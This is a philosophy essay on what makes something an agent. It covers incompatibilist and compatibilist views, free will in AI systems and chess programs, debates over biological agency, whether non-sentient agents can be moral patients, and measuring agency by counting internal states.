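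Steward anticipates part of this. She allows that if someone knocks over the first of four dominoes, the fall of the third may settle whether the fourth falls, even though that outcome was already inevitable. She denies only that the third domino settles it at the time of its fall. Clarke's belief example targets that denial, and it seems to me to succeed. Other critics also accept much of Steward's picture, but not her argument that agency is incompatible with determinism. *Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (2013) accepts her case against explaining actions wholly by events inside the agent, but not her case against determinism. In *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, Beebee (2014) thinks the incompatibility needs a stronger argument.

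Steward's view also has an odd consequence for physics. She argues that since agents exist, determinism is false. But physicists still disagree about whether quantum mechanics is fundamentally deterministic. David Bohm's version is deterministic, and it makes the same predictions as the standard version in ordinary laboratory conditions. If Steward is right, anyone who watches a spider spin a web has evidence against Bohm's version that no physics experiment has supplied. It seems more likely that we could learn that Bohm was right and still say that spiders spin webs.

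### The disappearing agent

According to a Philosophy Now review of her book, Steward also worries that the agent disappears from an account that equates reasons with brain states that cause other brain states. If a desire and a belief cause a woman's arm to rise, she seems to be merely the place where this happens.

One reply is that a thing doesn't disappear when we describe how its parts work. When enzymes break down a woman's lunch, she still digests it. So she needn't vanish from the description, but digesting isn't acting in the full sense. Someone who favours event causation must still say which inner events amount to her taking part. David Velleman proposed that a desire to act for reasons plays this role. When that desire strengthens whichever motive seems best supported, he says, the agent herself has backed that motive.

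Whether or not Velleman's proposal solves the problem of the disappearing agent, indeterminism does not. If an agent's brain states made it only 60% likely that her arm would rise, her own role would be no easier to identify than if they made it certain. Derk Pereboom uses the problem against libertarians who rely on undetermined events. He argues that if the events leave open which decision follows, nothing about the agent settles which one does.

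### Acting without free will

Compatibilists think a deterministic world could contain free agents. Sceptics about free will are more useful here because they separate agency from free will. Pereboom denies that we have the control over our actions needed to deserve blame or praise, but he doesn't deny that we act, deliberate and respond to reasons.

His best-known argument relies on this. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), Professor Plum reasons selfishly and kills Ms White for his own advantage. Pereboom gives four versions of the story. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him rigorously to be selfish, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first version and that no later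 version adds anything that would make him responsible.

Compatibilists usually reply either that ordinary causes differ from manipulators or that Plum is responsible even when manipulated. But both sides generally assume that Plum kills White. If determinism alone meant that he didn't act, it would be pointless to ask whether he deserved blame for what he did.

Some philosophers think we cannot deliberate without believing that more than one option is open to us. Even if they are right, the belief could be false. Pereboom holds that deliberators need something weaker. A woman choosing between two jobs must not yet know which she will take, and she must think that her deliberation will affect which one she takes. Both can be true in a deterministic world.

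### Eight criteria for natural agents

In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) try to show that a whole agent can be a cause without anything non-physical. They want to answer three suspicions: that the environment determines what the organism does, that some part inside it is the real cause, and that its smallest physical constituents do all the causing. They propose eight criteria, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

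| Criterion | What it asks of a system | Possible under determinism? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, and a state out of equilibrium with the surroundings | Yes |
| Persistence | Lasting long enough to have effects | Yes |
| Endogenous activity | Starting some of its activity from within | Yes |
| Holistic integration | Parts that continually adjust one another | Yes |
| Low-level indeterminacy | A microscopic state that does not fix the next one | No |
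| Multiple realisability | Responding to patterns that many microscopic arrangements can produce | Yes |
| Historicity | An organisation that selection or learning has shaped | Yes |
| Agent-level normativity | Signals that are good or bad for the whole system | Yes |

Endogenous activity does not require indeterminism. Potter and Mitchell use it to answer what they call external determinism, which is only the claim that the environment fixes what the organism does. Their account of bacterial swimming shows how that claim could be false in a deterministic world. A receptor detects food and a chain of signals reaches the flagellum, but the cell's metabolic state keeps modifying the chain. The same food can therefore lead to different movements in a hungry and a well-fed cell, even if food and metabolism together fully determine each movement.

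They use indeterminacy mainly to make room for causes above the microscopic level. They rely on quantum mechanics, which in its standard form gives only probabilities for the outcomes of certain interactions between systems. They say indeterminacy is necessary but not sufficient for higher-level causation, since many physical systems evolve at random within those probabilities. Organisms are different because selection and learning have given them standards for which patterns to respond to and which to ignore.

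But multiple realisability seems to give patterns a causal role even without chance. A neuron fires when enough signals reach it within a short period, and for most neurons the exact timing doesn't matter. We can change the microscopic details and the neuron will still fire if the total stays above the threshold, but if we change the total, it may not. Potter and Mitchell conclude that the firing depends on the pattern and not on the details. This is a good argument, but it would be just as good in a deterministic world. A transistor also responds in the same way to many slightly different voltages. And if microscopic causes did leave no room for other causes, it isn't clear why making them partly random would help.

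Potter and Mitchell could answer that in a deterministic world the first moment fixed all the selection and learning, so the organism contributed nothing. That is close to the consequence argument again. It may count against the idea that the organism is the ultimate source of what it does, but a bacterium's ancestors would still explain why it swims towards sugar. Potter and Mitchell also don't think that a system needs free will to be an agent cause. They think free will also requires the ability to reason about one's own reasons, which a bacterium surely lacks.

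### Unpredictability and quantum physics

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) argues that an autonomous system must be unpredictable from outside. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its result much faster than by running it. Azadi calls a system autonomous if it has internal states that its present input doesn't fully determine, uses them to generate actions, and exchanges information with its environment. His first theorem states that such a system must be able to carry out any computation if it aims to achieve arbitrary goals. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so some questions about whether the system will reach its goal can't be answered by any general method either.

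This kind of unpredictability is compatible with determinism. In Azadi's model, the agent's present state and input determine its next state. In John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules, each step likewise follows from the one before, yet there are questions about the game that no algorithm can answer in general.

The theorem also covers less than the paper's conclusion suggests. The proof matches each state of a universal computer to a state of the agent and assumes that the agent's rules can reproduce the computer's steps. Few agents aim at arbitrary goals. A garden sprinkler with a timer and a moisture sensor, for example, arguably meets all three conditions for autonomy, but its rules only control watering, and anyone who reads its manual can predict what it will do.

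In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Emily Adlam, Kelvin McQueen and Mordecai Waegell argue that a purely quantum system cannot meet the requirements for agency. They require an agent to model the world, use the model to compare possible actions and reliably perform the best one. For example, someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus has to picture herself walking in the rain and sitting on a late bus, which requires two copies of her model of the morning. The no-cloning theorem says that no process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, so they argue that a purely quantum system cannot build the model or duplicate it as needed. They also show that even if the system were given the copies, the linearity of quantum dynamics would prevent it from reliably picking the best action.

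The result shows that deliberating requires stable information that can be copied. A purely quantum system in the paper's sense evolves without collapse or decoherence and therefore lacks the random events that libertarians hope for, so the result doesn't show that randomness is useless to agents. It also doesn't contradict Potter and Mitchell, whose organisms are not purely quantum systems. The paper is explicitly neutral about determinism and allows an agent to choose with some randomness, provided its choices aren't entirely random.

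### List on free will in machines

List's case for free will in AI systems depends on three conditions: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. An agent has causal control if its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. For example, when List raises his arm to vote, he would not have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and he would still have raised it in similar circumstances if he had that intention.

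List thinks we should credit a system with all this if we need to in order to explain its behaviour. Political scientists explain votes by assuming that people evaluate several parties and pick one, which presupposes that they have alternatives. He says that if our best explanation of an AI system's behaviour has the same form, we have the same reason to think that the system chooses.

An incompatibilist will object that a computer running a deterministic program never had an alternative. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a system has four microscopic states, and state 1 always leads to state 3 and state 2 to state 4. At the level of agency, we describe states 1 and 2 both as "undecided", state 3 as "says yes" and state 4 as "says no". The system has only one possible future given its microscopic state, but two given only that it is undecided.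 So a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another.

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't settle what the extra possibilities amount to. If the system was in state 1, it was never going to say no, and describing it less finely doesn't change that. A tossed coin also has two possible futures if we describe it only as "in the air". List can answer that the coin is not an intentional agent and that we can't explain choices without agent-level possibilities. That is a good defence of explaining people in this way, but incompatibilists want an ability to do otherwise given everything that was actually the case, and List's possibilities don't provide it.

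List also considers the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. He thinks this is largely an empirical matter and cites evidence that some models represent places and dates consistently. Another objection is that AI systems act only when someone prompts them. He replies that a hibernating animal is still an agent when it is awake, and that a drone watching a coastline for months could respond to threats nobody had listed for it. Some think free will needs consciousness, but he says the two are conceptually separate. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising work on the moral status of algorithms, states the opposing view that algorithms cannot act otherwise because they have no intentions. List would accept that intentions and the ability to act otherwise are linked, but would ask why a sufficiently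 complex system could not have intentions.

List's account ties free will to intentional agency more closely than most accounts do. If explaining something as an intentional agent always presupposes that it has alternatives, then such an agent lacks free will only when its control fails, as he thinks happens when people act under compulsion. Even if calling something an agent implies that it has free will, this would be only a capacity that List also attributes to well-organised companies and that doesn't conflict with physics.

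### Accountability without free will

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They do not dispute that responsibility requires the ability to choose freely, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists among the traditional conditions for responsibility.

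Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent if it is interactive (it and its environment act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (its experience can change the rules by which it changes state). They count an agent as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. If two such systems look after hospital patients, and one kills its patient while the other cures its patient, Floridi and Sanders think both are moral agents, even if we cannot see which of them is human. They think that learning that one is a machine should not change our minds.

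Floridi and Sanders reject the objection that a machine isn't free. They argue that it could have acted differently had it chosen differently, and that it could have chosen differently because it is informed, autonomous and adaptable. They admit that blaming software would be absurd, so they distinguish responsibility from accountability. Calling a machine accountable means identifying it as the source of the harm, and people can then repair, isolate or delete it.

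*Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* objects that only conscious beings can sensibly be called accountable, since praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can feel pride or shame. The dispute is partly about what "accountable" means. If it means being a fitting target for censure, the objection is convincing, and Floridi and Sanders concede most of it by not calling the machine responsible. If it means being the system we have to fix, consciousness is irrelevant. On either meaning, the objection gives us no reason to deny that the machine acted.

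### Could the chess program have moved otherwise?

Computational Complexity (2005), a blog post on whether a chess program has free will, quotes the computer scientist David McAllester. Boylston Chess Club's *Chess, Artificial Intelligence and Free Will?* (2005) reproduces his remarks. McAllester thinks it is fair to say that a program considers options and evaluates consequences. When he has not yet decided between two options, he says, his situation seems no different from that of a program that has not finished calculating.

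A simple chess program looks four moves ahead, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score, breaking ties by a fixed rule. It keeps no memory of earlier games. Suppose it moves a knight in a certain position. If we restore that position and the state of the machine, it will move the knight every time we run it. If we then shift an enemy bishop by one square, so that the knight would be lost on its new square, the program pushes a pawn instead.

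The program could not have pushed the pawn in the original position if that means making a different move with the same past and the same laws, at least as long as the hardware works as designed. The consequence argument and Steward's argument require this sense of "could have". Adding the usual random number generator would not help. Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, point out that such generators produce exactly the same sequence each time the computer restarts. If we connected the program to a Geiger counter and let radioactive decay break ties, it could have moved otherwise in the incompatibilist's sense, but it would be strange to say that the Geiger counter had turned it into an agent.

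In Moore's sense the program could have done otherwise, because it would have pushed the pawn if that move had scored highest. It also had the general ability to push the pawn. This ability is a real feature of the program, as a comparison with a program whose programmer forgot to include castling shows. Neither program castles in this position, but only the first would if castling were the best move. Taylor and Dennett think that when we ask what something could have done, we usually want to know how it behaves in slightly different circumstances. The program's response to the bishop is the relevant evidence here.

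List's sense is harder to apply. If we say only that the program is trying to win from this position, several moves fit the description. If we add its scoring rule and search depth, only the knight move fits. List does not credit a chess computer with free will, because we can explain it just as well by treating it as a device that maps each position to the next. He would say otherwise of a system too complex for anyone to explain that way. Whether a system has free will then depends partly on what we can explain, which is awkward for someone who regards free will as a real capacity of the system.

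None of these answers affects whether the program made the move. If a spectator enters the pawn move while the program is still calculating, the program didn't move the pawn, just as Dretske's rat doesn't move its paw when the scientist moves it. When the program's own search selects the knight move, the immediate cause is inside the program. That is enough for minimal agency, even though the search would select the same move every time.

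## Is "agent" a human concept that misleads when applied elsewhere?

Some philosophers and biologists would not call a chess program an agent, though it may be a minimal one. They think the word gets its meaning from talk about people, who believe, want and intend things.

### Intention, belief and self-reflection

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson argues that someone acts for a reason when a desire and a related belief cause what she does. Suppose a woman walks to the shop. She wants milk and believes the shop sells it, but she also wants to see a friend who works there. She may have gone for only one of these reasons. Davidson thinks the best account of how that reason differs from the other is that it alone caused her to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting view the standard theory of action.

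Nothing in this theory excludes animals. A dog that wants to catch a cat and believes it is up a tree could act for a reason too. Davidson ruled this out with a separate argument in *Rational Animals* (1982), using an example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, and the dog barks up the oak. We would naturally say the dog believes that the cat went up the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Davidson doubts that we can answer such questions about a dog, or that the dog has the many other beliefs about trees that a belief about an oak requires.

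Davidson's main argument concerns surprise. A man who thinks there is a coin in his pocket is surprised to find none. Davidson takes this surprise to involve the man realising that his belief was false, so the man must have the concept of a belief as something he can hold even though it is false. Davidson thinks a creature can get this concept only by communicating with others about a world they share. He therefore concludes that creatures without language have no beliefs and so cannot act.

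It is doubtful that having beliefs requires having the concept of a belief. A dog that finds its bowl empty at dinner time looks again and then goes to find its owner. To do this, it has to register that the bowl is not as it expected, but it doesn't obviously have to think about its own expectations.

Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports that some biologists apply the word "agency" only to humans because humans deliberate consciously about what to do. Requiring conscious deliberation would exclude much of what humans do. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road has no time to deliberate, but her braking is still an action.

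### A spider and a paramecium

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt describes a spider walking along the ground. He then imagines that a boy has tied strings to its legs and makes them move in the same pattern. As with Dretske's rat, the spider moves its legs in the first case but not in the second. Frankfurt thinks this is the same contrast we draw between a person raising her arm and someone else lifting it for her. A spider has no intentions of the kind Davidson describes, so the contrast can't depend on them. Frankfurt warns philosophers against a parochial bias that makes them overlook how widely the idea of action applies.

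Frankfurt also thought that the standard theory is mistaken even about people. He imagines a man at a party who intends to spill his drink as a signal to his accomplices to start a robbery. The man is so anxious about the plan that his hand trembles and the drink spills. A desire and a belief caused the spill, but he did not spill the drink on purpose. In Frankfurt's view, action depends on whether the agent guides the movement as it happens. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the controls, but she is still driving because she is ready to steer or brake.

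Guidance is a stricter requirement than having an internal cause. A person's pupils widen when the light fades. This movement has an internal cause and serves a purpose, but Frankfurt says that a mechanism in the person guides it and the person does not. He doesn't say much about how to distinguish movements a spider guides from those guided only by a mechanism inside it.

In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), Tyler Burge uses the paramecium to argue that agency existed before minds of any kind. A paramecium is a single-celled organism that swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs. When it bumps into something, it backs away, turns and sets off again. Burge doesn't think it has beliefs or even perceives anything, but he counts its swimming as "primitive agency" because the whole organism moves in a coordinated way that serves its needs. By contrast, pumping out excess water is the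 activity of one part, a small sac inside the cell.

It is hard to say where primitive agency stops. Burge wanted to exclude bacteria, yet a swimming bacterium also coordinates its parts and meets its needs. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, objects that Burge's account is trivial because no observation could refute it. That would be a serious fault in a hypothesis about why paramecia swim, but it is less serious if Burge is only classifying behaviour, since a classification can be useful even if no experiment could refute it.

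A follower of Davidson can accept everything Frankfurt and Burge say about spiders and paramecia, yet she might call what these creatures do "guided behaviour" and keep "action" for what people do for reasons. Little else but the word would then be in dispute, because she would have granted that doing differs from undergoing even where there are no intentions. In *A Hermeneutical Back-and-Forth Between Different Approaches to Agency*, Stankozi observes that people who start from the human case tend to set the bar for agency very high, while people who start from bacteria tend to attribute it very freely. She recommends going back and forth between the two starting points.

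### Agency as a missing piece of biology

In 2022, the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh argued that biologists need the concept of agency. In their definition, as quoted in Quanta Magazine, agency is a living system's capacity to take part in "its own persistence, maintenance, and function" by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets. They define a goal as a state that the system reliably reaches or maintains by responding adaptively across a range of conditions. They say agency in this sense is an empirical property that doesn't imply intention or consciousness.

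They think it can fill three gaps left by research that focuses on genes. The first is how an organism develops its features, since the same genes can produce different results. For example, a water flea that detects chemical traces of predators may grow a protective helmet, while a genetically identical one in safe water does not. The second is inheritance, because parents pass on more than genes. The third is the origin of new traits such as the insect wing, which they say selection on random mutations cannot explain by itself. In *What is Agency?* (2023), Virenque and Mossio, who work in a different tradition, also say that biologists have neglected something about organisms since Darwin.

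Biologists already use the term plasticity for what happens to the water flea. They call the full set of forms that one set of genes produces in different environments a norm of reaction. *The intellectual vacuity of attributing "agency" and "purpose" to organisms* (2024), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, argues that the agency Sultan and her colleagues describe is nothing more than norms of reaction.

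### The case against biological agency

*Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (2025), by James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, makes the most detailed case against the idea that all organisms, with or without nervous systems, have a capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

According to one argument, natural selection already explains why organisms seem to pursue goals. Animals that looked for food left more offspring than those that did not, so today's animals look for food. If goals belonged to organisms in some further way, we should be able to find goals that selection did not supply. Humans have some, such as winning at chess, but only because they can represent new goals to themselves. Some insects seem to have a goal contrary to reproduction when they lay their eggs on car bonnets, but they evolved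 to lay eggs on water and mistake the shiny metal for it.

DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that we can infer goals from behaviour. An animal's body reaches death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but nobody thinks death is its goal. We also can't call a response adaptive just because it looks good for the animal. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die soon afterwards, and males kept away from females live longer. We have to count offspring to find out whether the frenzy is adaptive.

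Their third argument is against the idea that the organism "as a whole" controls its parts. To test whether something is a cause, scientists change it and watch what else changes. But nobody can change a whole yeast cell without changing any of its parts. Scientists can change the voltage across a cell's membrane, which affects the proteins that let charged particles through, and those proteins affect the voltage in turn. Here something at the level of the cell acts on its parts, but an ordinary mechanism explains how, and saying that the voltage has agency would add nothing to the explanation.

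The bacterium *E. coli* digests glucose when it can and switches to lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is present. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to describe this as a switch between two stable states, controlled by two proteins that respond to the sugars, rather than as a decision. A layer of liquid heated from below can also switch between several stable patterns of flow. They say that if switching were enough for agency, the liquid would have it too.

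They distinguish two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which yeast, ferns and mammals share and which selection explains. The other is cognitive, and perhaps very few species have it. They conclude that biological agency is "cryptically cognitive", meaning that people who use the concept describe mindless organisms in psychological terms without admitting it.

DiFrisco and Gawne support this diagnosis with psychological research. In a 2020 study by Roberts and colleagues, participants judged statements such as "The Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light". Some had to answer within about three seconds. Even people who rejected such statements when they had time to think tended to accept more of them under time pressure. DiFrisco and Gawne acknowledge that such findings do not show that organisms aren't agents. At most, the findings explain why people would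 believe that organisms are agents even if they weren't.

### The replies

In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, Philip Ball replies that DiFrisco and Gawne mistake a phenomenon for a theory about it. Photosynthesis is real, and it works by molecules absorbing light and passing electrons along. Nobody objects to the word "photosynthesis" just because we could describe those molecular events instead. Ball thinks agency is likewise a real property of organisms that results from mechanisms and evolved by selection. He agrees that some writers have claimed more than this, and he does not defend them.

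Ball also denies that selection has already explained agency. Knowing that hunger is an adaptation doesn't explain how the brain represents hunger or what a hungry animal will do next. Selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not whether a particular fox will give up, which depends on how hungry it is, whether it has young to look after and how far ahead the hare has got. Ball imagines a theory of agency that would explain how organisms combine such factors and settle conflicts between goals, but he doesn't yet have one.

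His claim that a phage pursues a bacterium just as a fox pursues a hare, only by simpler means, undermines his case. "Phage" usually means a virus that infects bacteria. Such a virus can't propel itself and drifts until it bumps into a bacterium. If that is what he means, he sees pursuit where there is none, which is the mistake DiFrisco and Gawne warn about. His point does hold for white blood cells, which follow bacteria by their chemical traces.

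Ball makes a better point about Heider and Simmel's film of moving shapes, which DiFrisco and Gawne treat as evidence that people see purposes that aren't there. Heider and Simmel designed the movements to tell a story, so viewers are right to detect a purpose behind them, though they would be wrong to attribute it to the shapes themselves.

Sultan replied in a statement to Quanta Magazine that the critics misunderstood the proposal. She says there is nothing "supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" in it, because the agency she means results from physical processes and expresses neither conscious desire nor intention. This answers the suspicion that she believes in a mysterious force, but not Coyne's complaint that she has renamed the norm of reaction.

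Okasha distinguishes the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they behave as if they were, a distinction that neither side always observes. A biologist might say that a mother rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it will not survive and doesn't want to waste milk on it. This can be a good way to see why the behaviour evolved even if the rat knows no such thing, so the biologist needs only the as-if claim. Sultan and her colleagues make the stronger claim that organisms really are agents. Okasha told Quanta Magazine that "agency" in such claims is very often just a fancy synonym for plasticity.

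### Is agency either old news or psychology in disguise?

In Quanta Magazine's version of the critique, "agency" refers either to something biologists already study or to an almost mystical force that explains no more than the eighteenth-century vital force did. In the journal article, the second possibility is psychology applied to things without minds.

If "agency" just means plasticity that serves the organism, then Sultan, Moczek and Walsh have not found a cause that other biologists missed. But the word is also harmless, because calling the water flea an agent does not credit it with a mind or anything else Coyne would deny. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that the word still misleads, since it suggests something like thought. That is a reason to define it and perhaps to avoid it in textbooks, but the objection is to what readers may infer, not to what the biologist claims.

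If agency is instead meant to explain what mechanisms and selection cannot, DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism seems right. Saying that a wound heals because the body has agency and pursues healing doesn't identify the signals that start the process or explain why it sometimes fails. Sultan and her colleagues invited the objection by saying that we need a different kind of explanation whenever a mechanism's effects depend on its context. As DiFrisco and Gawne point out, biologists usually deal with context by including more of it in the mechanism. For example, a stem cell may become one type of cell or another depending on signals from the surrounding tissue, so biologists study those signals.

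A third possibility, which Fulda defends in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, is that one goal can explain behaviour that different mechanisms produce. If a fox finds one gap in a hedge blocked, it looks for another, and it may dig if there isn't one. It uses different muscles each time. If we know the fox is after a hare on the other side, we can see what these movements have in common and predict what it will try next. This explanation is compatible with an account of the fox's nerves, and for simpler organisms it needn't assume any thought.

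DiFrisco and Gawne grant that attributing agency yields very basic predictions, such as that an organism will avoid damage, but they think such predictions are useful only when we know nothing about how the organism works. This seems too strict, since the programmers of a chess program can read every line of its code and still find it quicker to say that the program is protecting its queen. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a middle position. They say that goal-based explanations can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but they also warn about what such explanations may leave out.

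The article also concludes more than its arguments support. DiFrisco and Gawne say they are criticising only one conception of agency. They set aside others, including the economist's and the one used in artificial intelligence, which counts a thermostat as an agent. Yet they conclude that agency is a psychological concept that applies only where psychological explanations are useful. A thermostat senses the temperature and responds to it whether or not psychology helps explain it. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that the word's meaning "comes from human interpersonal discourse". The word may have begun there, but words can take on new meanings. "Inertia" comes from a Latin word for idleness, and physicists now use it without implying that objects are lazy.

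DiFrisco and Gawne's argument about gradual evolution has a similar weakness. Some biologists say that bacteria have a little agency and humans have a lot. DiFrisco and Gawne compare this to saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little, which explains nothing about how flight evolved. The comparison works if agency means conscious deliberation, since bacteria surely have none. If agency means guiding one's own movements, bacteria may have some, in which case the comparison fails.

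In one of their examples, a planet's gravity can heat a moon from within, by an amount that depends partly on what the moon is made of. Some of the causes are therefore internal, but nobody credits the moon with agency. Okasha could answer that the immediate cause has to be internal, and that here it is the planet's gravity. Still, a volcano erupts because pressure builds up inside it, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't count as a minimal agent. Calling something an agent in this sense therefore tells us very little else about it.

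### Sliding from a weak sense to a strong one

People who suspect that the word "agent" brings in human properties unnoticed are right about one kind of argument. Someone shows that a system is an agent in a weak sense and then draws a conclusion that holds only for agents in a stronger sense. For example:

1. The immediate cause of a bacterium's swimming lies inside the bacterium, so the bacterium is an agent.
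2. Agents do things because they want something.
3. So the bacterium swims because it wants something.

The first premise is true of minimal agents and the second of intentional agents. No single meaning of "agent" makes both premises true, so the conclusion does not follow. This fallacy, called equivocation, is easy to miss in a long essay, where many pages may separate the two uses of the word.

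Quanta Magazine's essay is mostly careful, but it comes close to this fallacy when it discusses evolution. Animals that start eating a new plant or move to a new habitat face new selective pressures, so their behaviour can affect how their descendants evolve. Biologists call this behavioural drive. The essay points out that no gene tells an animal to eat the new plant, says that "the organism itself takes the initiative", and concludes that it is too late to exclude agency from evolution.

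Behavioural drive requires only that animals do something new and that this affects which of them leave offspring. The insects that lay eggs on car bonnets meet both conditions, but nobody would say they show initiative. The theory involves agency in the sense that animals do things. Phrases such as "takes the initiative" suggest that an animal considers its options and picks one. Some animals may well do this, but we would need other evidence to show it.

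Ball quotes a passage from the biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett that shows how to use the weak sense properly. They say that agents in their "carefully limited perspective" need only a structure that lets them use information to perform tasks, beginning with keeping themselves going. They need not be conscious, understand anything or have minds. A biologist who adopts this definition can call a white blood cell an agent and ask how it combines the chemical traces of two bacteria when it follows one of them, without going beyond the definition. To claim that the cell is disappointed when the bacterium gets away, she would need further evidence, because being an agent in this sense is not evidence of disappointment.

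A simple test is to replace "agent" with its definition throughout an argument. "The cell is an agent" becomes "the cell uses information to perform tasks." We can still ask what information the cell uses, but we need another premise to conclude that it minds failing.

### Could agency without feeling make something a moral patient?

Slipping from a weak sense of "agent" to a strong one matters most when people draw moral conclusions. Many philosophers think that only sentient beings, those that can feel pleasure or pain, are moral patients. Peter Singer argues in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a stone has no interests for a schoolboy to harm by kicking it along the road, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it will suffer.

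Some philosophers think that agency could be enough to make a being a moral patient, even if it feels nothing. Shelly Kagan is sympathetic to this view in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). One argument for it is that a being has an interest in getting what it wants, and anything with interests of its own is a moral patient. A robot might feel nothing but have lasting aims, make plans to achieve them and revise the plans when they fail. If it really wants to finish the map it is drawing, then destroying the map sets back its interests, so the robot is a moral patient.

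Human cases give some support to the idea that getting what one wants matters apart from how it feels. A man wants his wife to be faithful, but she has an affair and hides it so well that he never finds out or feels any worse. Many people think his life has still gone worse. Someone who believes that wants matter only in sentient beings can answer that the man loves and could be hurt, and that we have no reason to expect the same judgement about something that has never felt anything.

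David Chalmers imagines beings he calls Vulcans, who are conscious but feel no pleasure, pain or emotion. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one for a small convenience. If he is right, a being can be a moral patient without being able to suffer. But Vulcans are conscious, so the case does not show that agency is enough to make a being without experiences a moral patient.

Another objection is that a being without feelings can't really want anything. The robot keeps returning to its map, but a river also keeps returning to its course, so wanting must involve something more. If it involves being pleased or displeased at how things turn out, the robot wants nothing and the argument fails. If it involves representing a goal and choosing steps calculated to reach it, the robot wants to finish its map and the argument survives the objection. But a company also represents its targets in documents,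 and its managers choose steps towards them. People who think companies are intentional agents would then have to say that we can wrong a company for its own sake, quite apart from its employees and owners, which few would accept.

This argument doesn't concern agency in the weak senses. A thermostat meets the artificial-intelligence standard for an agent. If that were enough to make something a moral patient, we would have to consider the thermostat's interests before letting a room get cold. Anyone who claims that it has even very slight interests needs to explain how a cold room is bad for the thermostat and not just for the people in it, and the fact that it switches on the heating doesn't explain this.

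She could instead add a condition that the thermostat fails. Paul Taylor argues in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every living thing, even one that feels nothing, has a good of its own that we can damage, while a machine's purposes come from its makers. Whether a system's goals can be its own is a separate question. If Taylor is right, a tree is a moral patient because it has a good of its own, not because it senses light and grows towards it.

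*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, 2024) avoids the slide. It considers whether agency might make some AI systems moral patients even without consciousness, but the agency it has in mind is what it calls robust agency, which involves pursuing goals by way of something like beliefs, desires and intentions. The claim that robust agency is enough for moral patienthood is open to all the objections above. But anyone applying the argument to a particular program has to show that the program has such states, which takes more than showing that it senses its surroundings and responds to them.

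## Does the size of a system's internal state make it an agent?

Someone who wants to call a bacterium or a program an agent without crediting it with wants or feelings could try counting its possible internal states. This count can be defined without referring to humans.

This criterion is based on the idea that a system with very few internal states can only react to its current input. A doorbell rings while someone presses the button, regardless of earlier presses. A swimming bacterium compares the sugar level around it with the level a few seconds ago, which it records in chemical marks on its receptors. If the level is rising, it tends to keep going, and if not, it soon turns in a new direction. Two bacteria in the same water can therefore behave differently if they came from places with different sugar levels.

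### Counting states

If a system has *N* possible states, its size in bits is log₂ *N*. A thermostat whose switch is either open or closed has two states, or 1 bit. Ten two-state memory cells together have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, or 10 bits. Each additional cell doubles the number of states and adds one bit.

A raw count of a system's possible states gives absurd results as a measure of agency. Physicists can use a substance's measured entropy to work out how many microstates it has, meaning detailed arrangements of its atoms and their energy. For a kilogram of quartz at room temperature, specifying one microstate takes about 7 × 10²⁵ bits. By this measure, the quartz would be far more of an agent than a thermostat if we counted only the positions of the thermostat's switch. Counting the atomic states of both would be fairer, but the result would then depend mostly on which was heavier.

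To fix the count, we should include only states that persist, which excludes most of the stone's microstates. The stone's atoms vibrate trillions of times a second, so any particular arrangement disappears almost at once and cannot carry information about the past.

But some states of a stone do persist. Volcanic rocks can preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from the time they cooled, and geologists can read it millions of years later. This record has practically no effect on what the rock does, so we should also require that a state change what the system does next. And we should count two states separately only if something can reliably tell them apart despite random noise. For example, a closed switch doesn't enter a new state when its lever moves slightly to the left, because it is still closed.

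Computer scientists have an exact version of this idea for machines that work in steps. Two states are equivalent if the machine would respond the same way to every sequence of inputs, whichever one it started in. We group equivalent states and count the groups. If a machine has ten memory cells but only reads one of them, it has two groups, so its internal state counts as 1 bit rather than 10.

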